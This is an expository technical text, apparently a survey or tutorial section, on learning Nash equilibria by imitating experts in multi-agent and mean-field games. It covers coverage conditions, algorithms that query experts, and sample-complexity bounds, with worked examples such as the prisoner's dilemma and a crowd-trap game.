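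With a detour of 101 steps, the same mistake produces a cloning error of 0.00005, and the gap is still about 9. In any one game, enough data would correct the clone, because the experts reach the final state. But how small the cloning error must be for the clone to be safe depends on the length of the detour, which has no limit across games.

This is another form of the coverage problem. With the shorter detour, the deviator spends 90% of its time in a state that makes up 0.46% of the recordings, a ratio of nearly 200. Best-response continuity describes games in which players have no reason to shift abruptly to such states when the clone is slightly wrong, but it doesn't remove the need for data on them.

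### Checking the condition without knowing the game

Calculating δ requires finding best responses, which depend on the rewards and the transitions. A learner with only recordings has neither. It can't even determine whether the experts have dominant strategies, because recordings of constant cooperation look the same whether cooperating is always best or a threat sustains it.

This knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as the rules of an auction. Someone who has it can use the bound after training by measuring the cloning error on fresh demonstrations and putting it into the formula. But for a game with no obvious structure, finding δ may be as much work as measuring the Nash gap directly. Even when the game is known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given occupancy error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, according to Bergerault and colleagues.

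Bergerault and colleagues estimated δ for a small game of tag on a two-by-three grid. One player chases the other, and they swap roles when they collide. The chaser receives a constant penalty, and both players receive a penalty for trying to leave the grid. They calculated an equilibrium, added noise to it to produce 400 imperfect copies, and computed a best response to each. Both δ and the Nash gap tended to rise with the cloning error, and the gap stayed below the bound.

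The experiment confirms that the bound holds, but the bound is of limited use in this game. Because the discount factor is 0.8, the bound multiplies δ by 25, while no Nash gap can exceed 10 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound therefore gives no information once δ reaches 0.4. The method also relied on full knowledge of the game, which is enough to compute an equilibrium without any demonstrations.

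### A unique best response

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues expect cloning to also work well when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's, because a player who best-responds to one expert then matches the other expert's recorded behaviour exactly.

Taken literally, this condition requires a player's complete policy to be the only best response. Play must then reach every state where the player has a choice, because changing an action in an unreached state doesn't affect the player's reward. If the best response is unique only in the states the experts visit, cloning can still fail, as it does in the three-state pennies game from Freihaut and colleagues' later paper.

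Entropy regularisation can produce uniqueness in the literal sense. It adds a bonus for randomness to each player's reward, equal to a temperature τ times the entropy of the player's action probabilities. Entropy is highest when all the actions are equally likely. A best response then takes the form

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a)/τ ),

where Q(s, a) is the player's expected total reward after action a, including later bonuses. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. A player therefore no longer switches abruptly from one action to another when their order changes. And because the experts try everything occasionally, they visit every state that any sequence of actions could reach.

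Regularisation has a large effect in rock-paper-scissors. Against the clone that chooses rock 33.4% of the time, paper earns 0.001 per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.001. With a temperature of 0.1, the regularised best response chooses paper 33.7% of the time, rock 33.3% and scissors 33.0%. It differs from equal proportions by a total of 0.007, compared with 4/3 without regularisation.

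Bergerault and colleagues varied the temperature in their game of tag, using 250 imperfect copies with a wider range of noise. Higher temperatures tended to lower δ, even at cloning errors of about 0.01, which they consider achievable in small games with tens of thousands of examples. They caution that a lower δ may not reduce the Nash gap in a particular game, because the bound isn't tight. They also hypothesise that risk aversion could make best responses more stable.

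Regularisation may provide extremely thin coverage. If an action is worth 9 points less than the alternative and the temperature is 1, an expert takes it about once for every 8,100 times it takes the alternative. At a temperature of 0.1, the expert would practically never take the worse action. States reached through serious mistakes therefore remain almost absent from the recordings, even though their probability is above zero.

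A higher temperature τ improves coverage but moves the experts further from an equilibrium of the original game. A player who maximises reward plus the bonus can give up as much as τ·log A in reward per step, where A is its number of actions. With four actions and a temperature of 0.1, that is up to 0.14 per step. A perfect copy of the experts gives up the same reward, so a player who cares only about the original reward can gain by deviating.

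The learner can't add this randomness to the recordings afterwards. Smoothing the clone's policy would make it try more actions, but wouldn't show how the experts respond to them. Regularisation helps with a fixed dataset only if the experts already acted with this randomness. Researchers often model human experts' irrationality by assuming that they do.

### Similar states

A game can have far too many states to visit them all, but many may be alike. A driver who knows how to handle one congested roundabout can handle another. Viano and colleagues study games in which a learner can use such similarities. A feature map φ(s, a) describes each state and a player's own action with a list of d numbers, such as the number of cars ahead and whether the turn leads onto a main road. In a linear Markov game, if the other players follow the experts' policy, then

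P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ w.

The learner knows the features but not the weights M and w. If two situations have the same features, they have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for what happens next. A game with few enough states to list is the special case where each combination of state and action has its own feature. Viano and colleagues also extend the result to n-player games that aren't zero-sum, provided that linearity holds whatever the other players do.

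The cloned policy uses the same features and chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(η φ(s, a)ᵀθ). Cloning chooses θ to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, and η sets how sharply the policy favours the action with the highest score φ(s, a)ᵀθ. Viano and colleagues assume that policies of this form can come arbitrarily close to the experts' policies.

To measure coverage, let φ̄ be the deviator's average feature vector at a given step when the others play as experts. Let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the experts' recorded states and actions at that step. The feature-level coefficient is

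C_φ = max √( φ̄ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ̄ ),

where the maximum runs over players, steps and best responses to the policies the learner might produce. It is small if the recordings often contain features like the deviator's. If the deviator's features point in a direction that the recordings lack, it is infinite. (In the theorem, a small term added to Λ keeps the coefficient finite for any one dataset, but it then grows without limit as the dataset does.)

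Suppose half the recorded feature vectors at some step are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), and a deviator is in an unrecorded state with features (½, ½). The state-level ratio is infinite because the experts never visit this state. But Λ has ½ in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so the feature-level value at this step is √(½ + ½) = 1, the same as if the deviator had not left the recordings. Viano and colleagues explain that their coefficient can be finite when the state-level one is infinite because the learner can infer what to do in an unrecorded state from similar recorded ones.

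Linearity lets the proof avoid counting states. Let W(s′) be the clone's error in state s′. Its average over the states a deviator reaches next is φ̄ᵀ Σ M(s′)W(s′), which depends on the deviator only through φ̄. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds this average by C_φ times the square root of the average of W² over the experts' states, apart from the small term. To reach a Nash gap of ε, cloning needs a number of demonstrations of order

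H⁵ C_φ² d B² / ε²,

where B limits the size of the weights and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The number of features d appears, but the number of states doesn't.

Features with a low coefficient aren't necessarily good. Suppose φ(s, a) is the same number c for every state and action. Then φ̄ is c, Λ is c², and C_φ is 1 whatever the experts did, so every situation looks covered. But the linear model holds only if every action in every state has the same consequences. The policy also gives all actions the same score, so it must choose among them with equal probability. Viano and colleagues conclude that the best features have the lowest coefficient among those that still satisfy the assumptions.

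The assumptions are more restrictive than this suggests. If the experts never reach a state s′ at some step, its probability is zero after every recorded state-action pair. Under the linear model, it is then also zero for any linear combination of the recorded feature vectors. A deviator can therefore reach s′ only by first producing features that the recordings don't cover, which makes C_φ infinite at that earlier step. The deviator with features (½, ½) must have done this to reach its state. So in an exactly linear game, the feature-level coefficient is infinite whenever a best response reaches unrecorded states.

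Features still help in such games, because data from one state also informs the learner about other states that share its features, so it needs fewer demonstrations. But to act well in states that never appear in the demonstrations, the clone has to generalise correctly from the behaviour it has learned, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

An experiment by Viano and colleagues shows that copying the experts can succeed or fail in the same game, depending on the model used to copy them. Two players race to a goal in the corner of a three-by-three grid. The first to arrive gets 1 and the other gets −1. With a separate feature for each combination of the 72 possible pairs of positions and four moves, 288 in all, cloning fitted the recordings perfectly but didn't bring the Nash gap down to zero. It also failed with 80 features describing relations such as the direction of the opponent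 and the goal, although these seem well suited to the task. With a small neural network of 262 parameters, the Nash gap fell to zero.

Viano and colleagues take this success as a sign that the network's features have a small coefficient. But they also report that state-level coverage is infinite in this game, so the exact linear theory can't explain the result. More probably, the network's simple form led it to the right moves in positions it had never seen. That is encouraging, but the failure of the 80 relational features shows how hard it is to predict which description of a game will generalise.

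A company also can't find out by calculating C_φ before it releases a clone. Viano and colleagues report that their first attempts to estimate the coefficient in advance failed, and that the problem might be hard even with a tool that returns a best response to any policy. They therefore also developed a method that doesn't depend on the coefficient, for cases where the learner can query the experts.

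## What changes when the learner can question the experts?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a million recorded games of cooperation don't show what the experts would do after a defection. A learner that can question the experts can find out by having one player defect once, which moves the game to the state of broken trust, and asking both experts what they would do there. They answer "defect", and because they never randomise, the learner now knows their complete policies. In the second game, where the experts leave the same recordings but cooperate even after a defection, they answer "cooperate". The learner still can't tell which game it is in, but copying the answers gives a Nash gap of zero in both.

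The learner has to question a randomising expert more than once in the same state, because each answer is a single action drawn from the expert's policy. In the three-state pennies game, 100 answers in the pennies state give the learner as much information about the expert's policy there as 100,000 demonstrations when only one in 1,000 includes that state.

In a game, querying the experts can make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable, while knowing the transitions may not help at all. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues point out that the reverse is true with a single player, where querying the expert gives no advantage over cloning in the worst case, but knowing the transitions reduces the number of demonstrations a learner needs.

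In the usual setting, the learner can ask the experts about a state only after reaching it through play. It therefore needs a way to find the states that matter to a deviating player, even though it doesn't know which rewards would make deviating worthwhile.

### Trying every deviation

The most direct solution is to try everything a player could do, as Tang and colleagues do in BLADES, which extends DAgger to games. BLADES starts with a policy cloned from recordings. In each round, like MALICE, their algorithm for fixed recordings, it runs the game under every deviation by every player and updates the policy to reduce the worst-case error. To measure the imitators' error, BLADES queries the experts for what they would recommend in each state the game reaches, while MALICE reweights recorded states.

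If the final error is ε, the regret gap is at most of order εuH, where u limits the damage that one joint action can do. MALICE has the same bound, but here the experts don't have to visit every state. Tang and colleagues also give an example in which the regret gap is that large, so the bound can't be improved.

In the original junction game, for instance, the imitators' cloning error is zero, although player 1 can gain 98 points by deviating. BLADES tries the deviation that leads to the junction, where the experts recommend a₃a₃ and the imitators play a₁a₁. If a complete disagreement in one state counts as 1, the error averaged over 100 steps is now 0.01. After one answer from the experts, the learner can correct the imitators' action at the junction, and the deviation then leads back to the lower track.

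As with MALICE, the difficulty is the number of deviations. In the race on a three-by-three grid, each player has four moves in each of 72 states. Even if a deviation depends only on the state and not on the recommended move, there are 4⁷² possible deviations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Tang and colleagues also don't say how many answers the learner needs to make the error small.

### Asking only along best responses

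Most of these deviations would gain nobody anything. The Nash gap depends only on the best ones, so the learner can concentrate on those. MAIL-BRO, which Freihaut and colleagues introduced in May 2025, gets them from a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes one player's policy and returns a best response to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, each round works as follows:

1. The oracle returns a best response to each imitator's current policy.
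2. The learner plays each imitator against its best response and draws one state from that game.
3. It asks the expert whom the imitator copies for one action in that state.
4. It makes that action slightly more likely in the imitator's policy for that state.

If the expert answers with action A, the new policy in state s is

π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( η [1{a = A} − π(a | s)] ),

where 1{a = A} is 1 if a is the expert's action and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose an imitator cooperates half the time after a defection, the expert answers "defect", and η is 0.2. The imitator's probability of defecting rises from 50% to 55%.

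The best response changes whenever the imitator does, and the relevant states change with it, so the learner can't treat this as an ordinary fitting problem. Freihaut and colleagues therefore bound the squared error averaged over all K rounds, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The reward a player can gain depends on the error rather than its square, so the Nash gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(1/4). Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ expert answers, and halving the gap takes 16 times as many. The algorithm returns the policies from a randomly chosen round, and the guarantee holds on average over that choice.

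Assuming access to the oracle is a strong assumption, because a best response depends on rewards that the learner never sees. A navigation company might approximate the oracle by paying a few drivers to find shortcuts whenever it updates the new app. But anyone who can compute best responses in a two-player zero-sum game can in principle find an equilibrium without experts, for example through fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. MAIL-BRO is therefore most useful as a step towards an algorithm without an oracle.

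### Looking for disagreement

MURMAIL, from the same paper, replaces the best responder with an opponent that looks for states where the imitator and the expert disagree. In each state, this opponent receives the reward

‖πᴱ(· | s) − π(· | s)‖²,

the squared difference between the expert's action probabilities and the imitator's. This has nothing to do with the rewards of the game. No other opponent, including a best responder, can lead the imitator into states where the average disagreement is larger. If the learner makes the disagreement small along this opponent's path, it is small along every deviation.

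The same idea works in the prisoner's dilemma, although the game isn't zero-sum. An imitator that always cooperates agrees with the expert until someone defects, so the opponent gets no reward before then. After a defection, the squared difference between the imitator and the expert is 2, the maximum. The opponent therefore learns to defect immediately, the learner asks the expert what to do in the state that follows, and the imitator learns to defect there. The opponent then no longer gets a reward for reaching that state.

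The learner doesn't know the expert's probabilities, so it has to estimate the reward from answers. Leaving out the state, the squared difference expands to

Σ πᴱ(a)² − 2 Σ πᴱ(a) π(a) + Σ π(a)².

The learner can calculate the last sum from its own policy. For the middle sum, it asks the expert for an action A and looks up π(A), which equals Σ πᴱ(a) π(a) on average. The first sum is the probability that two independent answers from the expert are the same, so the learner asks for a second action A′ and checks whether it matches. The estimate is

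1{A = A′} − 2π(A) + Σ π(a)².

With only one answer, the learner would compare A with itself, so the first term would always be 1 and the learner would overestimate the disagreement wherever the expert randomises. Suppose the expert shows heads half the time and the imitator already does the same. The true disagreement is 0, but the single-answer estimate is always 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The opponent would keep returning to a state where the learner has nothing left to learn. With two answers, the estimate is 0.5 when they match and −0.5 when they don't, which averages to 0.

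The two answers have to be independent. A program can easily draw twice from the same policy, but a person who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which brings the error back. If the expert never randomises, the second answer adds no information.

Without the oracle, the learner needs many more answers from the experts. The disagreement changes after every update, so the learner has to train a new opponent for each imitator in every round. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ answers per round, and there are on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. The total is therefore on the order of 1/ε⁸, so halving the Nash gap takes 256 times as many answers.

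Freihaut and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce this burden in practice. Since the imitators change only slightly between rounds, the learner can train each new opponent starting from the previous round's. It can also update its policy with the answers it collected while training the opponent, although the proof doesn't allow this. Finally, it can clone the behavior in the existing recordings first, so that its questions mostly concern states the recordings don't cover.

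### Exploring first, then cloning

MURMAIL needs repeated training because each opponent looks for the current imitator's errors. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut and colleagues, October 2025) avoids this with MAIL-WARM, an algorithm that collects data on every state a deviator could reach with reasonable probability and then clones the experts once.

It builds on the earlier analysis of cloning, which needed data from games between a deviator and an expert. If an expert plays in one seat, the other player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The learner can therefore use reward-free exploration, a single-agent method that Jin and colleagues developed in 2020 to collect data that is useful whatever the rewards are.

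In the exploration phase, the expert continues to play as player 2 while an explorer replaces the expert for player 1. For each state s and step h, the explorer gets an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called EULER runs for N₀ games with this reward, and the learner keeps all N₀ policies it produces. With S states and H steps, this gives a pool of S·H·N₀ policies. The learner then plays N more games, drawing a policy from the pool for each one, and records the expert's actions. It then repeats the procedure with the roles swapped.

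In the imitation phase, the learner clones each expert from the games in which that expert faced an explorer. This is ordinary behavioural cloning, but the data includes the expert's replies to deviations.

The exploration phase puts a known limit on how poorly the learner's data can cover a deviation. For each state and step, a fraction 1/(SH) of the policies in the pool come from training to reach that state at that step. If N₀ is large enough, these policies reach it on average at least half as often as the best possible explorer would. The state is therefore at most 2SH times as frequent under any deviation as it is in the data. Freihaut and colleagues count actions as well as states, which raises the limit to 2SAH, where A is the larger of the two players' action counts.

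Write p(s) for how often a state appears in the data at a given step, e(s) for the clone's error there, and d(s) for how often a deviator would visit it when playing against the expert. Then

Σ d(s) e(s) ≤ 2SAH · Σ p(s) e(s) + a small remainder.

This is the same change of measure as in the analysis of recordings, but 2SAH replaces a concentrability coefficient that may be infinite. The remainder comes from states that even a policy designed to reach them visits with probability below some small δ. The learner may know nothing about these states, but a deviator can't gain much from them because it rarely reaches them.

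In the pennies game with a single pennies round, for example, S is 3 and H is 2. With these values, about one game in 12 or more reaches the pennies state, because the explorer in player 2's seat has learned to enter it. The learner can expect to see 100 of player 1's replies there within 1,200 games.

Cloning then needs on the order of S³A³H⁶/ε² games. The experts act at each of the H steps, so these games require on the order of S³A³H⁷/ε² expert actions. The experts also have to play in the practice games, which adds on the order of S⁴A²H⁸/ε actions. This term grows more slowly as ε shrinks, so the total is still of order 1/ε², but practice may take up most of the experts' time at realistic levels of accuracy. In the grid race, with 72 states, four moves and a horizon of 10, by these formulas, practice requires more expert actions than cloning until ε falls below about 0.006.

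### How many answers are necessary

No algorithm can improve on 1/ε². Freihaut and colleagues prove this by reducing their earlier example to the pennies state. The learner then has nowhere to explore and can question the experts without limit, but it still needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to tell the two versions of the game apart.

This limit arises only because the experts randomise. If they always choose the same action in a given state, the learner needs only one answer in each state it reaches.

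The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. H stands for 1/(1−γ) in discounted games. The algorithm in the last row represents states with d features, and B is an upper bound on the size of its weights.

| Algorithm | What it needs besides answers | Expert answers for a Nash gap of ε | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADES | Runs of the game under every deviation | Not known | Exponential in S |
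| MAIL-BRO | A best-response oracle | SA²H⁴/ε⁴ | Polynomial, plus calls to the oracle |
| MURMAIL | Two independent answers per state | S⁴A⁵H¹²/ε⁸ | Polynomial |
| MAIL-WARM | Experts who play against an explorer | S³A³H⁷/ε² | Polynomial |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | Experts who play against an explorer, and suitable features | d⁴B⁴H⁷/ε² | Polynomial |

The powers of H for MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL are probably too low. The proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1−γ) when it converts errors in individual states into a loss over the whole game. Restoring it changes H⁴ to H⁸ for MAIL-BRO and also raises the power for MURMAIL.

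A better dependence on ε doesn't always mean fewer answers. For a gap of 0.1 in the grid race with a horizon of 10, the formulas in the table give about 10¹¹ answers for MAIL-BRO, 2 × 10¹⁶ for MAIL-WARM and 3 × 10³⁰ for MURMAIL. With the corrected power of H, MAIL-BRO's figure rises to 10¹⁵, which is still below MAIL-WARM's. With MAIL-BRO's oracle, the learner doesn't have to find the right states itself. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and Freihaut and colleagues leave open how far the dependence on states, actions and horizon can improve.

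The formulas also suggest when questioning the experts is worthwhile. Cloning from recordings needs on the order of H⁴SA·C_max²/ε² demonstrations, which is less than MAIL-WARM's count if C_max is below SA·H^1.5, or about 9,000 in the grid race. A company whose logs already contain many drivers who ignored the advice may therefore do better to clone from those logs, if it has some reason to think their coverage is good.

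With more than two players, the number of expert answers the learner needs doesn't have to grow exponentially, although the number of joint actions does. Freihaut and colleagues sketch a version of MURMAIL that avoids this growth by learning each expert's policy separately, so the number of answers grows with the square of the number of players.

### Games with too many states to list

MAIL-WARM learns to reach each state separately, which is impossible in a setting with as many states as city traffic. In 2026, Viano and colleagues introduced LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, which replaces this with a single exploration run per expert. It applies to two-player linear Markov games, where a list of d features describes each state and action.

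Its explorer looks for unfamiliar features instead of particular states. Let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the states and explorer's actions recorded so far at a given step. The explorer's reward for an action with features φ is

√( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

which is large if φ points in a direction that the data hardly cover. If each combination of state and action has its own feature, the reward is 1/√(n+1) after n visits to that combination. It falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 visits. If states share features, a visit to one also makes the others more familiar, so the explorer doesn't have to visit them all.

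The name comes from LSVI-UCB, an established exploration algorithm that adds a bonus for unfamiliar features to the ordinary reward. Viano and colleagues set the ordinary reward to zero and slightly enlarge the bonus. As the number of games K grows, the largest unfamiliarity that any deviator could still find shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The learner then clones the expert's recorded replies.

The learner needs on the order of d⁴B⁴H⁷/ε² answers from the experts, and this number doesn't depend on the number of states or the coverage of existing recordings. The explorer can produce features that the experts never would, so the learner no longer has to infer the experts' replies from their ordinary play alone. But the features must still describe the game accurately and be able to represent the experts' policies.

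Features don't always improve the guarantee in small games. With a separate feature for each of the 288 combinations in the grid race, d⁴ is nearly 300 times S³A³, so MAIL-WARM has the better bound. Ignoring B, d would have to be below about 70 for the feature-based bound to be better. In a game with billions of states, using even several thousand features would greatly improve the guarantee.

Viano and colleagues also extend their approach to games without a fixed end. The guarantee for MAIL-WARM doesn't cover these games, because it relies on properties of EULER that hold only for finite horizons. For games that need a neural network, they use the network's last layer as the features. In their tests on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, the expert that the learner queries is a program that has solved the game.

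### Experts who have to play along

A game solver is an ideal expert because the learner can easily query it millions of times about any position. An old navigation app is nearly as good if the company can still run it. Human drivers would be much harder to question because they would have to say what they would do in traffic they have never seen, and their answers might differ from what they would actually do.

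The algorithms also differ in what they require of an expert. In BLADES, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL, the imitators play the game and the experts only answer queries. This is easier for the experts, but it puts partly trained imitators in control while a deviator tries to steer them into situations they handle badly. In MAIL-WARM and LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, an expert has to keep playing in one seat while an explorer in the other makes moves no sensible player would make.

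On real roads, both approaches would require deliberately causing unusual traffic, including jams and blocked junctions, so the company would have to use a simulator that runs the old app. The simulator can leave out how much drivers value their time, but it has to predict correctly how traffic develops after a deviation. These are the predictions the company has the least data to check.

The analysis assumes that the learner can start a new game as often as it likes and that the experts' policies never change. Both conditions can hold when the experts are programs. But in the prisoner's dilemma between real people, the explorer's first defection would end cooperation for good, so the learner could not start a fresh game for the next test. Human experts might also notice that their opponent keeps making absurd moves and start to play differently. The learner would then clone how they respond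 to an explorer instead of how they respond to a player who hopes to gain by deviating.

A company that already has good logs can avoid some of these costs by asking the experts only about what the logs leave out. MURMAIL can start from a policy cloned from the logs, but its guarantee doesn't cover how many answers this saves. Viano and colleagues leave open how a learner could adapt the number of questions it asks to the logs it already has.

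### What an answer is worth away from the usual path

Even if the experts answer honestly about a state they never reach, their answer may be a bad move there, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can increase their expected reward from the start of the game by deviating.

Suppose a small firm is deciding whether to enter a large firm's market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the large firm earns 2. If it enters, the large firm can share the market, which earns each firm 1, or start a price war, which costs each firm 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the large firm plans to respond to entry with a price war, and the small firm stays out. The small firm would lose money by entering, and the plan costs the large firm nothing as long as the small firm stays out.

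If the learner asks the large firm's expert what it would do after an entry, the expert answers that it would start a price war. A learner that copies this answer recovers the experts' equilibrium, with a Nash gap of zero, whereas one that planned to share the market would give the small firm a reason to enter. But if a small firm enters anyway, by mistake or because it doesn't believe the threat, the learner that copied the expert starts a price war and earns 2 less than it could have by sharing.

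An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no player could gain by deviating from it, starting at any state, even one the players never reach. The price war does not meet this condition. None of the algorithms can make such an equilibrium subgame perfect, because they copy the experts' replies and have no rewards they could use to improve them.

The problem can arise without a threat that would hurt the player who carries it out. In the pennies game with Δ = 0.5, player 1 deters player 2 from entering the pennies state by showing heads there with any probability between 40% and 50%, but only 44.4% is an equilibrium within that state. An expert that shows heads 50% of the time is still part of a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, but if player 2 enters by mistake and then shows tails, the expert earns less than it could.

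Published experiments largely avoid this difficulty because their experts give good answers in every state, which real experts may not do. For the grid race, Freihaut and colleagues calculate the experts' policies with a method that solves the game from every state. The solvers for Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four also find the best move in every position.

A more serious problem arises if the experts' replies wouldn't deter anyone. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate because each believes the other would punish a defection, but both would forgive it. They are in a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since either could gain 20 points by defecting in every round. When the learner asks what they would do after a defection, both answer "cooperate".

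A learner that copies these answers has a regret gap of zero and a Nash gap of 20, because it has the same regret as the experts. It can't detect the Nash gap without some information about the rewards, because experts in the second game give the same answers and are in equilibrium.

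## What happens when the population is very large?

A learner can't question a million drivers one by one or test every deviation by each of them. Mean-field games make such problems manageable by assuming infinitely many identical players. Then all that matters to a driver is where the driver is and how the whole population is spread across the roads. One driver who takes another route doesn't change that spread.

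Let mₙ(s) be the share of the population in state s at step n. A player's reward r(s, a, m) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, m) can both depend on this distribution. If everyone follows the policy π, the distribution at the next step is

mₙ₊₁(s′) = Σ mₙ(s) πₙ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, mₙ),

where the sum runs over states s and actions a. Write V(π′, π) for the expected reward of one player who follows π′ while everyone else follows π. The Nash gap is then the largest value of V(π′, π) − V(π, π) over all π′.

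### A deviation that nobody notices

In small games, an imitator can fail because the records don't contain the experts' replies to a deviation. In a mean-field game there are no such replies, because players respond only to the population distribution, and a single deviator leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, the experts can't deter a single player from deviating by threatening punishment.

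Copying the recorded behaviour exactly is therefore enough to recover the equilibrium. If the imitators act as the experts do in every state the experts visit, the population moves exactly as the expert population did. A deviator then faces the same conditions as it would among experts, where deviating gains nothing. It may enter a state that no expert visits, but no imitators are there either, so how they would act in that state doesn't matter.

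The danger comes from small errors that everyone makes at once. Suppose the new navigation app sends slightly too many drivers over a bridge. With a million users, these errors don't cancel out, and the bridge becomes more crowded than it was under the old app. The crowding makes the crossing less pleasant, which changes the rewards, and makes cars reach the next junction later, which changes the dynamics. If the old app adjusted to traffic, it would now recommend different routes, so the behaviour to copy changes as well.

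### How an error grows

Ramponi and colleagues use two Lipschitz constants to limit how much the population can affect each player, L_r for rewards and L_P for transitions. If two population distributions differ by a total of x = Σ |m(s) − m′(s)|, which is at most 2, replacing one with the other changes a player's reward by at most L_r·x and its next-state probabilities by at most L_P·x in total. If L_P is zero, the population does not affect the dynamics. For example, people on a crowded beach may enjoy themselves less but can still walk where they like.

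The table gives the factor that multiplies each kind of error in the bound on the Nash gap. Each error is its maximum over all steps, and r_max is the largest absolute value of the reward when the population behaves like the experts.

| Error | Factor if L_P = 0 | Factor if L_P > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning error | (r_max + 2L_r)H² | r_max H² + 2(r_max + L_r)(1 + L_P)^H / L_P² |
| Occupancy error of one imitator among experts | (r_max + 2L_r)H | r_max H + 2(r_max + L_r)(1 + L_P)^H / L_P |
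| Occupancy error when everyone is an imitator | (r_max + 2L_r)H | (r_max + 2L_r)H + 3L_P r_max H² |

If the dynamics don't depend on the population, the guarantees are close to those for a single agent, with a factor of H² for behavioral cloning and H for occupancy matching, where H is the horizon. If the dynamics do depend on the population, two of the three factors grow exponentially with H.

The proof splits a deviator's gain into four differences, where π is the imitators' policy and πᴱ the experts':

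- V(π′, π) − V(π′, πᴱ), the effect of the changed population on the deviator
- V(π′, πᴱ) − V(πᴱ, πᴱ), the gain from deviating among experts, which is never positive
- V(πᴱ, πᴱ) − V(π, πᴱ), the loss of one imitator among experts
- V(π, πᴱ) − V(π, π), the effect of the changed population on an imitator.

The loss of one imitator among experts is a single-player problem, because the population is fixed. The exponential term comes from the two effects of the changed population. If xₙ is the difference between the imitators' distribution and the experts' at step n, and ε is the cloning error, then

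xₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L_P) xₙ + ε.

At each step, the imitators' new mistakes add at most ε to the difference, and the existing difference can grow by a factor of 1 + L_P. With L_P = 0.25, the existing difference can double about every three steps. If L_P is zero, it doesn't grow, so xₙ is at most nε.

### Does this growth really happen?

An upper bound doesn't show that such losses occur. Ramponi and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight, and they knew of no lower bound for this setting. Instead, they simulated a game in which a crowd attracts more people.

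The game has a safe state with reward 0 and a trap with reward −1 per step. Nobody can leave the trap. Everyone starts in the safe state, where one action leads straight into the trap. The other action is an attempt to stay, which fails with probability L times the share of the population already in the trap, capped at 1. In this game L_P equals L. The experts always try to stay, and since nobody is in the trap, they always succeed.

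Suppose L is 0.25, the horizon is 30, and each imitator takes the wrong action one time in 1,000, which is a cloning error of 0.002. If the trap didn't attract anyone, an imitator would lose 0.43 points on average. But the few who make mistakes pull in others. The trap holds 3% of the population after 10 steps, 27% after 20 and 78% at the last step, and the average loss rises to 6.4 points.

Ramponi and colleagues ran this game with horizons from 3 to 100 and values of L from 0.01 to 0.5. As L increased, the loss per unit of cloning error came to grow exponentially with the horizon. They present this loss as the Nash gap, using a formula that incorrectly assumes a deviator loses nothing in this game. A deviator who always tries to stay put still ends up in the trap if enough others are there. In the example, deviating gains about 0.29 points, compared with 0.43 without the trap's attraction.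 For any L, the gain is at most εH²/4.

The simulation shows the value gap growing exponentially when everyone adopts the imitator, but it does not show exponential growth in the Nash gap. By contrast, the value gap in finite games is at most of order H² times the error. However, the bound for separately cloned players also grows with the number of players, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite population.

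One extra action makes the Nash gap grow exponentially too. Suppose players in the safe state can also hold on to a railing, which keeps them there whatever the crowd does. The experts are still in equilibrium without using it, because nobody is in the trap and both ways of staying earn 0. The imitators copy the experts and don't use it either, so 78% of them again end up in the trap. But a deviator who holds the railing loses nothing and gains the full 6.4 points. For very small errors, the Nash gap in this version is approximately

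(ε/2) · [ (1 + L)^H − 1 − LH ] / L².

With L = 0.25 and H = 30, this is about a quarter of the upper bound for cloning. Any bound that uses only the cloning error, the horizon and these constants must therefore grow exponentially for small errors. For larger errors, the growth stops when almost everyone is in the trap, and no player can gain more than H − 1 points.

A related difficulty arises even without imitation. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) consider a finite number of players using an exact mean-field equilibrium. They prove that in some games one player can gain an amount proportional to the horizon H by deviating, unless there are at least on the order of 2^H players, which is about a billion for H = 30. In a finite population, chance moves the distribution slightly away from its expected path, and the dynamics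 can amplify this difference just as they amplify a copying error.

Their upper bound also shows that exponential growth requires dynamics that amplify differences between two populations. If those differences shrink from one step to the next, a deviator's gain is at most of order H²/√N, where N is the number of players. Ramponi and colleagues' cloning bound still grows exponentially in that case, because its growth factor of 1 + L_P is always above 1.

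### Matching the whole population

The last row of the table of factors has no exponential term. It measures the occupancy error when everyone follows the imitator's policy, which Ramponi and colleagues propose to minimise. Earlier adversarial methods kept the experts' population fixed and trained a single imitator within it.

The error of one imitator among experts can differ widely from the error when everyone imitates. In the trap game, one imitator among experts has an occupancy error of only 0.06, because the experts stay out of the trap and it doesn't attract anyone. If everyone is an imitator, the error is 1.57 out of a possible 2. A learner that practises with the whole population imitating can therefore detect the drift that it would miss if it practised among experts.

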